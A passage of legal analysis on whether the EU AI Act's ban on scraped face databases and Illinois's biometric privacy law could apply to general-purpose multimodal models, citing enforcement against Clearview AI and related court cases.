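Authorities have already enforced people's rights to access and erase their data against Clearview AI, which runs a conventional face gallery. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Italy and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024. The breaches included failures to honour these rights. Italy also ordered Clearview to delete its data on people in the country. It is much easier to define what must be deleted from a gallery than from a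 set of model weights.

### The AI Act's ban on scraped face databases

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping (automated collection) of face images from the internet or security cameras. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it.

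The European Commission explained its reading in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published the same month. The guidelines are non-binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The guidelines' main example is a company that scrapes faces from social media and lets users search them, much as Clearview does.

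An argument that the ban also covers a general-purpose model could go like this:

1. The ban applies to using an AI system as well as selling one, so it can apply to a company that collects data for its own model.
2. The company collects face images from across the web without looking for particular people.
3. After training, the model can recognize some of those people in new photographs. A database falls under the ban if it can be used for face recognition, even if it also has other uses, and it can be decentralized.
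4. By training the model, the company has therefore created a facial recognition database from scraped faces.

The guidelines' exceptions give this argument some support, because the reasons for them don't fit a model that learns names from captions. The guidelines exempt face datasets used for training "where the persons are not identified", but many web captions identify the people pictured. They also exempt image generators that produce fictitious people, on the grounds that these don't lead to the recognition of real people.

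The opposing argument relies on the same guidelines:

1. A database is a collection of data specially organized for rapid search and retrieval, and a facial recognition database compares a new face with those stored in it.
2. A model's weights have no separate records and no stored faces to compare with. Training organizes them to predict text or match captions.
3. The system's purpose must be to create or expand a facial recognition database, and a general-purpose model has a much broader purpose.
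4. The ban doesn't apply if no AI system is involved in the scraping, and an ordinary web crawler is not an AI system.
5. All the conditions must be met together, so the ban does not apply.

The point about crawlers is the easiest to challenge. LAION, for example, used CLIP to discard poorly matched pairs, and a court might treat collection and filtering as one process. A developer could also claim that its scraping was targeted, as OpenAI's was in a sense when it collected pictures for 500,000 search terms. But the Commission treats collecting one group after another as untargeted if the end result is functionally the same as that of untargeted scraping, and 500,000 terms would be hard to describe as a specific group.

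The definition of a database is a much bigger obstacle to applying the ban. The argument that a model isn't a database seems stronger to me, because the guidelines describe comparing a face with stored faces, and a model that names someone from what it learned in training doesn't do that. A court could still decide that function matters more than storage, particularly if a provider advertised its model's ability to identify people. The ban would apply much more clearly to a company that used AI to scrape faces indiscriminately, computed an embedding for each, and stored the embeddings with names from the captions, because that would be a conventional gallery even if the embeddings came from CLIP.

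The AI Act has changed since the guidelines appeared. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the new prohibitions that took effect on December 2 concern "nudification" apps and child sexual abuse material, not face databases.

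A model's use could fall outside this ban and still be unlawful. According to the guidelines, other rules govern identifying someone, and the GDPR still applies to any personal data involved.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is unusual in the United States because it lets individuals sue companies. A company must inform people and get their written permission before it collects a "scan of hand or face geometry". Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law excludes photographs, but several courts have allowed claims over face scans made from photographs.

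For a multimodal model, it is difficult to show that anyone made such a scan. CLIP's image network processes the whole picture and does not have to locate or measure a face. A plaintiff could reply that its embedding still captures enough of the face to identify some people.

In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a US federal appeals court considered "face signatures" that Facebook had computed from photographs, including those of people without accounts, to check whether they matched its users. The court ruled that the law at issue did not cover these signatures because they could not identify the man who sued. By that reasoning, the law might not cover a model's embedding of a stranger it can't name, but might cover its embedding of someone it has memorized.

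A lawsuit over the app Lensa came closer to testing the law on generative AI. Lensa used Stable Diffusion to turn users' selfies into stylized portraits, and users accused its maker, Prisma Labs, of collecting their face geometry without proper consent. In 2023, a federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration, so the court never decided whether the law applied. The claims also concerned pictures that users had uploaded, rather than faces a model had learned from the web.

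If people whose pictures were in a training set sued, a developer that scraped and trained outside Illinois could also argue that the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in the state. In 2022, a federal court rejected claims against Microsoft for that reason, in a case over a dataset of faces taken from the photo site Flickr. If a court nevertheless found that a model's weights contained biometric information, the law would require the developer to destroy that information once it had served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever came first. Someone whose photograph a developer scraped may never have interacted with it, so it is unclear when the three years would begin.
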